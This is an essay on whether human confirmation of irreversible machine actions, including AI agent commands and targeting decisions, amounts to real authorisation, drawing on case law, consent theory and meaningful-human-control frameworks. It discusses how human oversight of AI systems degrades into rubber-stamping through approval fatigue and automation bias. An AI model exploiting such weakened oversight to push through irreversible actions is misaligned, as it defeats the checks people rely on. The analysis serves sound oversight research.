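# Whether human confirmation of irreversible machine actions amounts to meaningful authorisation

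## What confirmation, authorisation and irreversibility mean

Human confirmation is a safeguard in which a machine proposes or prepares an act that goes ahead only if a person says yes. Militaries use confirmation with decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. Software companies use it with software agents, AI systems that act through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or making payments. Confirmation matters most when nobody can undo the act, as with a strike that kills people or a command that erases the only copy of a company's records.

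A confirmation may be an authorisation, which is an exercise of authority that permits an act and makes it attributable to the person who authorised it. But the confirmer, the person who says yes, may have had a few seconds, a line of text and no real chance to say no. A confirmation given without the knowledge, time or freedom needed to judge the act is a nominal confirmation. People disagree about whether a nominal confirmation authorises anything and, if it does not, who is responsible for the result.

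### Three arrangements of person and machine

Engineers and officials usually describe the person's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the term in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out the three categories of human control that most debates about weapons still use. A weapon with a human in the loop delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects and attacks targets without any human input.

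The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operator can step in and end an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop" and operator-supervised weapons to "on the loop".

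Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels of autonomy for software agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot proceed alone, for instance because it needs a password or a sign-off on a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces the idea of such levels back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment.

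Confirmation exists only where the machine waits for a person's approval before acting. If the machine acts unless someone stops it, it can proceed without a response from the supervisor. If it acts alone, no one is there to approve the act. In both cases, any authority for the act has to come from an earlier decision.

Even so, "in the loop" covers more than confirmation. A pilot who picks a target and sends a homing missile after it is in the loop, but she started the act herself and confirmed nobody's proposal. US targeting doctrine uses the phrase in just this way. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the doctrine describes current practice as one "in which a human initiates actions" and foresees systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. Confirmation falls between the two, since the machine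 starts the act and a person completes it. (The Pentagon's reply to the report was that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.)

The labels also depend a good deal on who applies them. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which brakes a car automatically when traffic ahead slows. The driver is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car in front. Policy can change the label too. According to Just Security, Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

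DiNapoli's more serious complaint is that being "in the loop" requires no minimum quality of involvement. Someone who studies a target for an hour and someone who taps a button without looking are equally in the loop. Human Rights Watch similarly counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision was too limited to matter. Its report cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but still thought oversight ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Feng and colleagues observe that if a software agent needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous, its risks are close to those of an agent that needs no approval. We can therefore infer very little about the quality of an approval from the fact that a system asked for it.

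### Causing, permitting, authorising and answering for an act

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia article *Responsibility* retells. The captain insists that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss of his ship. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligent conduct, a civil court holds him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he remains morally responsible for many deaths. Hart drew four senses of the word from the story: the duties of a role, causation, liability, and the capacities that make a person answerable at all.

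Confirmation needs slightly different distinctions, because we also have to ask who had the standing to allow the act. Suppose a town's housing officer signs an order to demolish a house, relying on a surveyor's report that it is unsafe. The surveyor never visited the house and made up the findings. A guard unlocks the site gate, a driver knocks the walls down, and the owner later wins damages from the town.

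The driver caused the destruction. The guard permitted it, in the sense that he opened a gate he could have kept shut. The housing officer authorised it, because he alone had the power to order a demolition, and his signature made the driver's work an act of the town rather than vandalism. Most of the moral responsibility lies with the surveyor. Philosophers commonly tie moral responsibility to control over what happens and knowledge of what one is doing (or at least a fair chance of knowing), and the surveyor had both. The town is legally liable, since it has to pay even if its procedures were faultless.

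In practice, one person often fills several of these roles. For example, the driver would share the blame if he had noticed that the house was sound. The roles are still worth distinguishing, because people arguing about confirmation easily confuse them. The housing officer was blameless but still authorised the demolition, so showing that a confirmer was blameless does not show that she authorised nothing. Likewise, a court's finding of liability does not show that anybody exercised judgement.

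A confirmation permits the act by definition, because the act would not go ahead without it. The same is true of the guard's key. A stranger who pressed "approve" at an unattended terminal would also set the machine going, but he would have authorised nothing. The hard question is whether the confirmer is in the guard's position or the housing officer's, and how much she must know, and be free to do, to be in the officer's.

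### Irreversible acts and irreversible refusals

Most institutions tolerate some careless approvals because they can correct mistakes later. A manager who approves the wrong invoice can ask for the money back. A higher court can overturn a bad ruling, and a programmer can restore the earlier version of a file. Approval in these settings is one of several checks, and a later one may catch what it missed.

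An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or not without unacceptable loss. An inquiry may later establish what went wrong, and a court may punish or compensate, but neither can repair the harm. Scrutiny can prevent the harm only if it happens at or before confirmation. A nominal confirmation is therefore a much more serious defect for an irreversible action than for an expenses form.

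Irreversibility comes in degrees. If a company deletes a database and has last night's copy, it loses at most a day's work. If it has no copy, it may rebuild part of the records from invoices and old emails, slowly and with gaps. Nobody can bring back people killed in a military strike. Irreversibility also depends on timing, because a system that holds a deletion for a week before making it final gives people that week to cancel it.

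How irreversible an act is depends as much on the setting as on the act itself. The same command is a nuisance at a company that keeps backups but a catastrophe at one that does not, so people who never see the approval request have already helped determine its stakes. A system that is supposed to stop before irreversible steps must also be able to identify them. Feng and colleagues list this among the open problems for agents whose user is an approver, since an agent may have no reliable way to determine which of its actions are consequential. They think such agents are best suited to work with many low-stakes decisions, whereas irreversible acts are close to the opposite.

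A confirmer in doubt is often right to refuse, but a refusal can be irreversible too. If an air-defence crew declines to fire at what looks like a false alarm and the missile is real, the missile lands, and approving the shot afterwards won't help. The Department of Defense allows for this in its directive, which calls for reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, goes further, arguing that in a mass drone attack, requiring a human to approve every interception can lead to more deaths, civilian and military, than a supervised system that fires by itself within fractions of a second. The piece argues from reaction times and does not count casualties, so it shows how the rule could cause deaths but not how often it would.

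When a machine acts only after a human confirms, a confirmer who needs longer than the situation allows has in effect refused, whether or not she meant to. That default may kill people when the machine is defending against incoming fire, but it usually delays a delete command by only a few minutes.

### The officer and the engineer

Two invented cases make the differences easier to hold on to.

A decision-support system shows an officer a target, a vehicle on a road. A one-line summary describes it as a match for a rocket launcher that a drone filmed earlier that day. She has 30 seconds to approve a strike before the request lapses. She approves it, and the strike kills the people in the vehicle, which was a civilian lorry.

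An engineer is using a software agent to tidy up his company's servers. The agent asks for approval before each command. He has approved all fifty-nine requests so far in this session, and all were harmless. The sixtieth looks much like the others. He approves it, and the command deletes the company's only customer database, which has no backup.

The officer and the engineer both had the authority to approve the action and a button to refuse it, and neither meant any harm. But they fell short in different ways. The officer had almost no information and no time to get more, so even a very conscientious officer might have done the same. The engineer had no deadline and could see the full command on his screen, but he did not read it closely enough to know what he was approving. Her confirmation fits the definition of a nominal one fairly well. His is harder to classify, because it is unclear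 whether someone confirms "without the knowledge" needed when that knowledge was available to him. The consequences of refusing also differ. Refusing would have delayed the engineer by a minute, whereas people might have died if the officer had refused and the vehicle really had been a launcher.

Researchers have named some of the ways judgement can fail at such a moment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more and more approval requests. The officer may have shown automation bias, though it is hard to tell with so little other evidence. The engineer seems to have had approval fatigue.

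There are four competing views of what the two confirmations amount to. The simplest is that the officer and the engineer authorised what happened, because each had the authority to decide, could have refused, and said yes. A more demanding view is that a confirmation authorises an act only if the confirmer has enough knowledge, time and freedom to judge it. This idea is also behind calls for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard that requires people to keep enough control over the use of force to be responsible for it. Critics of the whole practice argue that confirmation puts the blame on the wrong person, because it makes the officer and the engineer answer for the failure of systems they barely controlled. Others hold that the authorisation came before either confirmation, from the people who chose the system, set its rules and limits, and decided to use it.

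## The view that the person who confirms has authorised the act

The simplest of the four views is that, by confirming, the officer and the engineer authorised what happened and should answer for it, because each was the last person who could have said no.

Defenders of the view have good practical reasons for holding the last person responsible. Many people contribute to a strike like the officer's, including the programmers, the drone crew and the commander who put the system into service. If the strike turns out to be a mistake, each of them can point to a later step where someone should have caught it. The confirmer can't, because no person comes after her. She is also easy to identify, because the system can record who approved what and when. Knowing that she will have to answer for the strike gives her a reason to examine it carefully beforehand, while it can still be prevented. If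 forty people shared the responsibility equally, each might assume that the others were checking.

These reasons are not enough on their own, because they would also support naming a convenient person in advance to take the blame, whatever she had done. The view needs a reason to think the act is the confirmer's own, and its defenders can find one in the law of causation.

### A voluntary act breaks the chain

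When one person creates a dangerous situation and a second person then freely chooses to do the harm, lawyers say that the second person's choice breaks the chain of causation between the first person and the harm. They call this choice a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the principle its classic statement in *Causation in the Law*. For the chain to break, the second person's intervention must be "free, deliberate, and informed", and he must be exploiting the situation without acting in concert with the first person.

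The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*. *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a criminal law blog, quotes the agreed facts. In September 1996 Marco Bosque, who lived in the same hostel as Kennedy, wanted something to make him sleep. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed him a syringe ready for injection. Bosque injected himself, gave back the empty syringe, and died. Prosecutors charged Kennedy with manslaughter.

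The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death. Lord Bingham reasoned that informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions, so a person who supplies the means does not cause the choice to use them. Bosque had injected himself "knowing what he was doing. It was his act." The Lords also overruled an earlier decision against a man who had held a belt tight around a drug user's arm during the injection. He had not caused the death either, because the user still chose to press the plunger.

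A machine's proposal is much like the filled syringe, because someone else has done all the preparation and only one act remains. After the confirmation, the missile flies or the command runs without any further choice, much as the drug spreads through the body. Defenders can therefore say that the confirmer used a syringe that the developers and commanders supplied.

Ordinary people, as well as judges, pick out causes in this way. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, drew on experimental psychology and found good support for abnormality and choice, the two main principles that Hart and Honoré had identified in ordinary thinking about causes. This is evidence that people reason in this way, though they could still be wrong to do so.

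The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued for a moral counterpart in 1981, and Pomona College's course notes *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) explain his argument. In his example, terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought that Abrams must refuse and that the terrorists alone would then be responsible for the deaths. He relied on what he called the principle of the intervening action. If A's conduct leads to a harm only through a later action by B, A is not morally responsible for the harm, provided that B either knew the relevant circumstances and intended the harm, or caused it recklessly. Gewirth's reason was that B's action is the more direct cause and, unlike A's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs.

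The lecturer at Pomona College objected that the principle applies to all actions, even when nobody's rights are at stake, and that its results then seem too strong. If the terrorists had asked Abrams only to read a statement on the radio, and he had refused out of stubbornness, the principle would still clear him completely. It would also completely clear a designer who made an approval screen confusing, as long as the people using it were reckless.

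Earlier contributors can still be criminally liable. In a passage that the Lords quoted in *Kennedy*, the legal scholar Glanville Williams explained that lawyers had to develop the idea of an accomplice because the final actor's choice prevents anyone who contributed earlier from being treated as a cause of the result. An accomplice is guilty of helping or encouraging a crime, even though he did not cause the result. (Kennedy was not liable as an accomplice either, but only because Bosque had committed no crime for him to assist.) Hart and Honoré's condition about acting in concert also matters here, because an officer and her commander work together by design, and a company that sets up an approval step wants its engineer to use it. It is hard to see the confirmer in either case as an outsider exploiting a situation that strangers had created.

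The causation principle also doesn't establish that the confirmer had authority to act. It can make the result her own act, but it would do the same for the stranger at the unattended terminal. The confirmer's authority has to come from her rank or job.

### The last clear chance

Civil judges once had a rule that came even closer to the defenders' idea. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man had left his donkey on a public highway with its legs tied. According to H2O's *Davies v. Mann*, a page from an open casebook, the defendant drove his wagon at a "smartish" pace, ran the donkey over and killed it. The donkey's owner had been careless, and at that time a claimant whose carelessness had contributed to his loss normally recovered nothing. But the owner won because, according to a textbook account reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service, the driver had a sufficient opportunity to avoid the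 danger by taking reasonable care. Lawyers came to call this the rule of "last clear chance" or "last opportunity".

In one respect this rule suits the view better than *Kennedy* does, because carelessness alone was enough to make the driver bear the whole loss. A confirmer who approves a bad strike without looking properly is in much the same position.

But the rule lost its purpose once courts could divide a loss between the parties. Steele, in *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*, traces how this happened in Britain. In 1939 a committee of lawyers recommended apportioning liability by degree of fault, as judges already did after collisions at sea. Under the 1945 Act, a careless claimant receives reduced damages instead of none. Four years later, in a case about a man killed while riding on the outside of a dustcart, Lord Justice Denning explained that earlier judges had picked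 out a single cause to soften the harsh rule that a claimant who was partly at fault got nothing. Now that judges could apportion damages, they could take all the causes into account.

The change was slower than Denning's account suggests. Steele shows that the committee wanted to keep the idea that one party's fault might be the sole cause of an accident. Viscount Simon, who had steered the Act through Parliament, still defended *Davies v Mann* on that basis in 1948. Later decisions about causation did much to end the idea's use. According to the casebook chapter *Plaintiffs' Conduct*, American states also began to replace all-or-nothing rules in the decades after the torts scholar William Prosser attacked them in 1953.

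So the last-chance rule was largely a way to avoid another bad rule, and its history gives little support to the idea that only the last careless person is responsible. Present-day negligence law also counts against the view. A later act breaks the chain of causation only if it was not reasonably foreseeable, according to *Novus actus* (2023), a guide by the law firm Mills & Reeve. A hurried approval after fifty-nine harmless requests is highly foreseeable, so in a negligence claim the people who designed the process might well be liable alongside the careless engineer.

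### Last actors who did not know

The reasoning in *Kennedy* depends on Bosque's knowing what he was doing, and Lord Bingham listed deception and mistake among the exceptions. If the last person to act did not know what he was doing, a criminal court may hold someone else responsible.

In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide to the federal criminal code by the Australian Attorney-General's Department, uses the case to explain the doctrine of innocent agency. The law treats the boy's act as the mother's own, so responsibility for the murder falls on her rather than on him, even though he was the last human in the chain.

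Ignorance can have the same effect for an adult as youth has for a small child. *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, a summary of a case from 1573, describes a man who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child, who ate it and died. The judges held that the husband was guilty of murder and that the wife, who did not know about the poison, was innocent. The Australian guide applies the same doctrine to a courier who unknowingly carries drugs into the country for an importer.

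A recent English murder case addressed how much the last person to act has to know. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, died in 2015, probably from a combination of whisky and a sedative called Dalmane. A jury convicted Benjamin Field of murdering him. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could treat Field's giving him the whisky as a cause of death unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal found the conviction unsafe because Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky, and Field's hidden intention did not make his choice uninformed. The Supreme Court agreed, and Field now faces a retrial, according to LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*. Lord Leggatt pointed out that a drink has the same effects whatever the person pouring it intends.

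The Court of Appeal thought the case would have been different if Farquhar had been given the sedative Dalmane without his knowledge. His decision to drink would then not have been fully informed, because the drug made the whisky substantially more dangerous.

By analogy, a confirmer needs to know what she is approving and how dangerous it is, but not what the system's makers hoped to gain from it. The officer knew that the strike would probably kill people, but not that the vehicle was a civilian lorry. The engineer knew that he was approving a command, but not that it would erase the database. Neither knew the fact that made the act a disaster, so neither made an informed choice to do the harm. The causation principle supports the view when the confirmer knew what she was approving, so it doesn't support it in these two cases.

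Still, we can't use the doctrine of innocent agency to decide who should answer in their place. The mother and the husband were guilty because they meant to kill. Under the Australian code, a court can attribute an innocent person's act only to someone who had the state of mind the offence requires. Nobody behind the officer meant to kill civilians, and nobody behind the engineer meant to destroy the database. Defenders can fairly reply that there may be no one other than the confirmer to hold responsible.

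### Signing without reading

Contract law gives defenders of this view a stronger argument, because a person can bind herself to terms she does not know. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a woman signed an order for a cigarette vending machine that turned out not to work. The order excluded all implied warranties in small print she had not read, and she sued and lost. According to ICLR's *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934), the official law report, the seller had not misrepresented the terms. Lord Justice Scrutton held that in the absence of fraud or misrepresentation a signature binds the signer, and "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not".

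McKendrick's *Contract Law* describes how the High Court of Australia strongly affirmed the rule as recently as 2004, in a dispute about the transport of influenza vaccine.

Lord Justice Buckley had earlier explained, in a passage that Alexi reproduces, that an unread document can still be the act of the person who signed it, because the signer may be "content to make it his act and deed, whatever it contained". This describes the engineer fairly well, since by the sixtieth request he was content to approve whatever the agent put in front of him.

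Clarke and Kapnoullas mention Lord Denning among the rule's critics, though as a young barrister he had won the case for the seller. They also list several exceptions, including misrepresentation and *non est factum* ("it is not my deed"), a plea for people who were fundamentally mistaken about what they were signing.

The exception for misrepresentation matters most for the officer. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (available from Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial law), a customer asked about a form before signing it. The shop assistant said it excluded liability for certain risks, such as damage to beads and sequins, when it actually excluded liability for any damage, however caused. The mistake was honest, but it was still a misrepresentation, so the cleaners could not rely on the clause. Like the customer, the officer relied on a short, inaccurate description of what she was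 approving. The engineer had the full command in front of him, and nobody misdescribed it to him. The signature rule would therefore treat the deletion as the engineer's act, but its exception would probably release the officer.

The exceptions to the rule also don't address one difference between signing a contract and approving a strike. The buyer of the vending machine risked only her own money, and the seller relied on her signature. The people in the lorry had signed nothing, and the officer had no right to gamble with their lives. At most, the rule shows that a careless approval can still be the approver's own act. We would need a further argument to show that such an approval is enough to permit an act that harms other people.

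### The duty to find out or refuse

The defenders' best answer to the problem of ignorance is that a confirmer's role is to check. Someone who accepts that role accepts a duty to inform herself or refuse to confirm, so she can't excuse her approval by pointing to her own failure to find out. This distinguishes her from the wife in the 1573 case, whom nobody had appointed to test apples, and from the nurse's son, who had not agreed to check medicines.

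The person who confirms usually also knows when she has too little information to judge, for instance because she has seen only one line of text. If she says yes anyway, she has chosen to take a risk with somebody else's life or property, which brings her close to the recklessness in Gewirth's principle. If confirmers refused whenever they could not judge, their superiors would soon have to give them more time and better information. Excusing confirmers who say yes anyway removes some of that pressure.

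This reply works well against the engineer. He could have read the command, asked the agent what it would do, or checked for a backup. All of this would have taken a few minutes.

It works much less well against the officer. She had no way to learn more within 30 seconds, so a duty to find out or refuse would be a duty to refuse. If every request reached her in the same form, she would have to refuse them all, including those where the vehicle was a launcher and people died because she had not fired. Soldiers often can't choose their posts, so a defender can't always reply that she should have turned hers down. Even if she had, her replacement would have faced the same screen and time limit.

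A further difficulty, even in the engineer's case, is that failing in a duty to check is different from authorising whatever gets through. A night watchman who falls asleep is to blame for sleeping, and perhaps for some of the loss when thieves empty the warehouse, but he did not authorise the theft. Defenders can reply that the watchman never said yes to anything, whereas the housing officer signed the demolition order and so authorised the demolition, even though the surveyor's report was false. The officer seems to me the better comparison for someone who presses "approve", though this depends on treating the press as equivalent to signing a formal order.

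On this view, the engineer therefore authorised the deletion and should answer for it. This is fairly convincing, because he had the authority, the time and the text in front of him. But it does not follow that he alone should answer for it. Somebody else left the company without a backup, and whoever set the agent to ask for confirmation before every harmless command made a careless approval more likely.

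The view also implies that the officer authorised the strike. Its defenders can add that she was largely blameless, as the housing officer was, but this weakens their practical argument. They wanted to hold the last person responsible partly so that she would take care, and this officer probably would not have found out what was on the road by taking more care.

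## The view that confirmation authorises only under certain conditions

On the more demanding view, a confirmation authorises an act only if the confirmer understood the act, meant to bring it about and could have refused. The officer therefore authorised nothing. She said yes without judging what the vehicle on the road was, because one line of text gave her no way to tell a launcher from a lorry. Medical ethicists have worked on similar conditions for decades, because much in medicine depends on whether a signed form amounts to permission.

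### Agreeing to an act and authorising it

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish authorising a treatment from assenting to it. In their example, a patient called John goes along with a plan because his doctor has ordered it. He is like a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal but hasn't given permission for it. To authorise the treatment, John would have to use his own authority to give the doctor a right to proceed, and accept some responsibility for what follows. He would also have to understand that he was doing this.

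On this account, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it when he authorises the treatment intentionally, with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by other people. The treatment need not be his own idea. By the same reasoning, a person could authorise a machine's proposal as fully as her own idea.

The patient gives permission for something to happen to his own body, whereas the officer permits harm to strangers, and her authority to do so comes from her post. We can use consent theory to help judge whether someone who has authority has actually used it, but not whether an army was entitled to give the officer that authority.

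To meet the condition about intention, a person must press the button deliberately and realise that she is taking responsibility for the action. An officer who thinks that "approve" only acknowledges receipt of a message has not authorised a strike. Nor has one who believes that her superiors have already decided and that her answer is a formality. Our officer and engineer both knew that their approval would set the machine going, but the engineer's intention was rather vague. He wanted the agent to tidy the servers. Faden and Beauchamp allow that people can authorise broadly and leave the details to someone else. But a patient who leaves the details of a knee operation to the surgeon hasn't agreed to an amputation, and permission to tidy the servers likewise doesn't extend to destroying the only customer database.

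The understanding condition depends on what the confirmer grasps, which may be more or less than the screen displays. A doctor who becomes a patient may need no explanation to give informed consent, while someone else can receive a full explanation and take in none of it. The engineer saw the whole command but did not understand what it would do, so on this view he did not authorise the deletion. This is the sharpest disagreement with the previous view, on which his approval was enough. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* likewise treats competence and voluntariness as insufficient if the person does not understand what she is authorising.

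As far as we know, neither confirmer was under another person's control. The officer's 30-second limit restricted what she could find out but did not force her to say yes. It would be different if her commander punished officers who let requests lapse.

Hospitals and courts often accept less than autonomous authorisation. Faden and Beauchamp describe a second sense of "informed consent", in which consent counts if it satisfies the institution's rules. Under a North Carolina statute, for example, a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient had not. A person can also autonomously authorise something without giving legally valid consent. In an invented case, Carol, aged nineteen, decides after careful thought to give a kidney to her twin sister, but her consent has no legal effect because people in her state can't consent to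 surgery until they are twenty-one.

A nominal confirmation is usually the reverse of Carol's consent. The officer's approval satisfied every rule of the system, so the launch was authorised in the institutional sense. The dispute is over whether it was also authorised in the first sense, and whether that matters. Faden and Beauchamp think it matters, because the rules exist to let people make autonomous decisions. Other things being equal, they would prefer rules that produced more autonomous authorisations, rejected fewer genuine ones and accepted fewer empty ones. A screen that accepts any click within 30 seconds will accept many empty authorisations.

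### Guidance control

Philosophers of free will have asked what makes an action a person's own. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) answer that the person must have "guidance control" over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain this theory and adapt it to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

Guidance control depends on the process that led to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call its mechanism. First, the mechanism must respond to reasons. This means that a person acting on it would, in a wide enough range of situations, recognise a strong reason against acting and hold back. Someone with agoraphobia fails this condition if he sees a person in trouble on the street and knows that he ought to help, but is unable to leave the house. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that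 other people may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but she fails this second condition because the reasons are someone else's.

A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew it was random and chose to rely on it. The engineer is in a similar position. By the sixtieth request, his mechanism was a habit of clicking "approve", and the habit did not respond to reasons, since he approved with an excellent reason to refuse on his screen. But he had let the habit take over, and could have noticed that he was no longer reading.

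Philosophers deal with such cases by tracing responsibility back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. The engineer's responsibility likewise goes back to when he stopped reading. It doesn't follow that he authorised the deletion, because a person can be responsible for something he never decided to do, as the driver is for the crash.

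### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea of a mechanism beyond one person's mind. When people act through an autonomous system, the mechanism includes the sensors, software and screens as well as the people. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over such a system.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains this to mean that the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, whereas engineers usually think of control as a causal connection between controller and machine.

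The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Wimbledon on television, see Roger Federer serve for the championship, and conclude that he has won. In fact rain has stopped play and you were watching last year's final. Federer then wins this year's match too. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

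The same test applies to a targeting system. The system tracks whether children are present at the target if it would report them when they were there and would not report them when they were not. A system can give the right answers for a long time and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

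The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

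In the officer's strike, the system reported a lorry as a match for a launcher. One error does not show that it fails to track launchers, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that we may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability. We would need to know what it was responding to. If it was matching the length of the vehicle and the tarpaulin over the back, it would have called many lorries launchers, much as the classifier would have called many huskies wolves. The officer could not have told from her screen whether the system was tracking launchers or only features like these.

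She had a strong reason not to kill civilians, and she would presumably have refused if she had known who was in the vehicle. The system would then have held its fire, so her decision did control the missile. But her decision did not depend on what was actually on the road, because everything she knew about the road came from the one-line summary. This would have been a problem even if the vehicle had been a launcher. If a school bus had been stopped beside it, she would have seen the same line and probably given the same answer.

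Whether the strike meets the tracing condition depends on facts outside the 30 seconds. The officer probably knew that people would hold her responsible. If her training also taught her how often the matches were wrong, and in what circumstances, she might meet both parts of the condition. If it did not, her commander might meet them, or an engineer who had tested the system and accepted responsibility for its use. But an engineer may assume that officers check each match, while the officers assume that engineers have made checking unnecessary. The system would then be outside meaningful human control, even though a human had confirmed every strike.

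This changes the argument about a duty to find out or refuse, which seemed to require something the officer could not do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that its designers must make this check reasonably easy. An officer could do this in training or before her shift. If she tried but the designers had made the check impossible, they would be at fault.

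Tracking and tracing don't amount to authorisation. Both are conditions on the whole system, so a weapon can satisfy them without any last-minute confirmation. They also don't require anyone to act well, so a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say she would clearly be culpable. The attack is attributable to her, but she had no authority to permit it.

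### Rival lists of what control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" is older than this theory. According to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the British campaign group Article 36 first used it in a 2013 report on UK policy. Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) says the phrase is meant to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible. It is now used well beyond weapons.

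*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper written with Article 36 for diplomats, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that she should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Horowitz and Scharre make the same point with the example of a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but her control is far from meaningful.

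The lists differ on what is missing from that room. Article 36 originally asked for adequate information about the target area, why a particular object had been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. It also required a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the result. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, asked for much more. It said a commander must have "full" awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

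Horowitz and Scharre thought that the second list described a kind of control that had hardly ever existed in war. Soldiers have lacked full knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. They proposed three elements instead:

- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
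- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey ranked arrangements by how much they leave to the human. Slightly simplified, his scale has five levels. At the first, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. The third is confirmation, in which the program selects a target and a person must approve it. The fourth and fifth correspond to weapons with a human on the loop and out of the loop.

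Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini use a version of this scale, but they first identify three roles for the human. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. As an "accountability attractor", she ensures that a court could hold someone criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", she ensures that a moral agent makes the life-and-death decision, out of respect for the people it affects. They would require one of the top two levels by default and allow lower levels only where states had agreed on an exception. Approval of a machine's chosen target might be acceptable where humans had already picked the target at the planning stage, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert.

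The officer's arrangement would therefore fail their default rule even if she had an hour to decide, because a machine had picked out a vehicle on a road that civilians were using. It is less obvious why choosing from a machine's list should be so much better than approving a single suggestion, since a tired officer could pick the first item every time. Ranking choice above approval makes most sense on the psychological assumption that comparing targets forces people to look at them.

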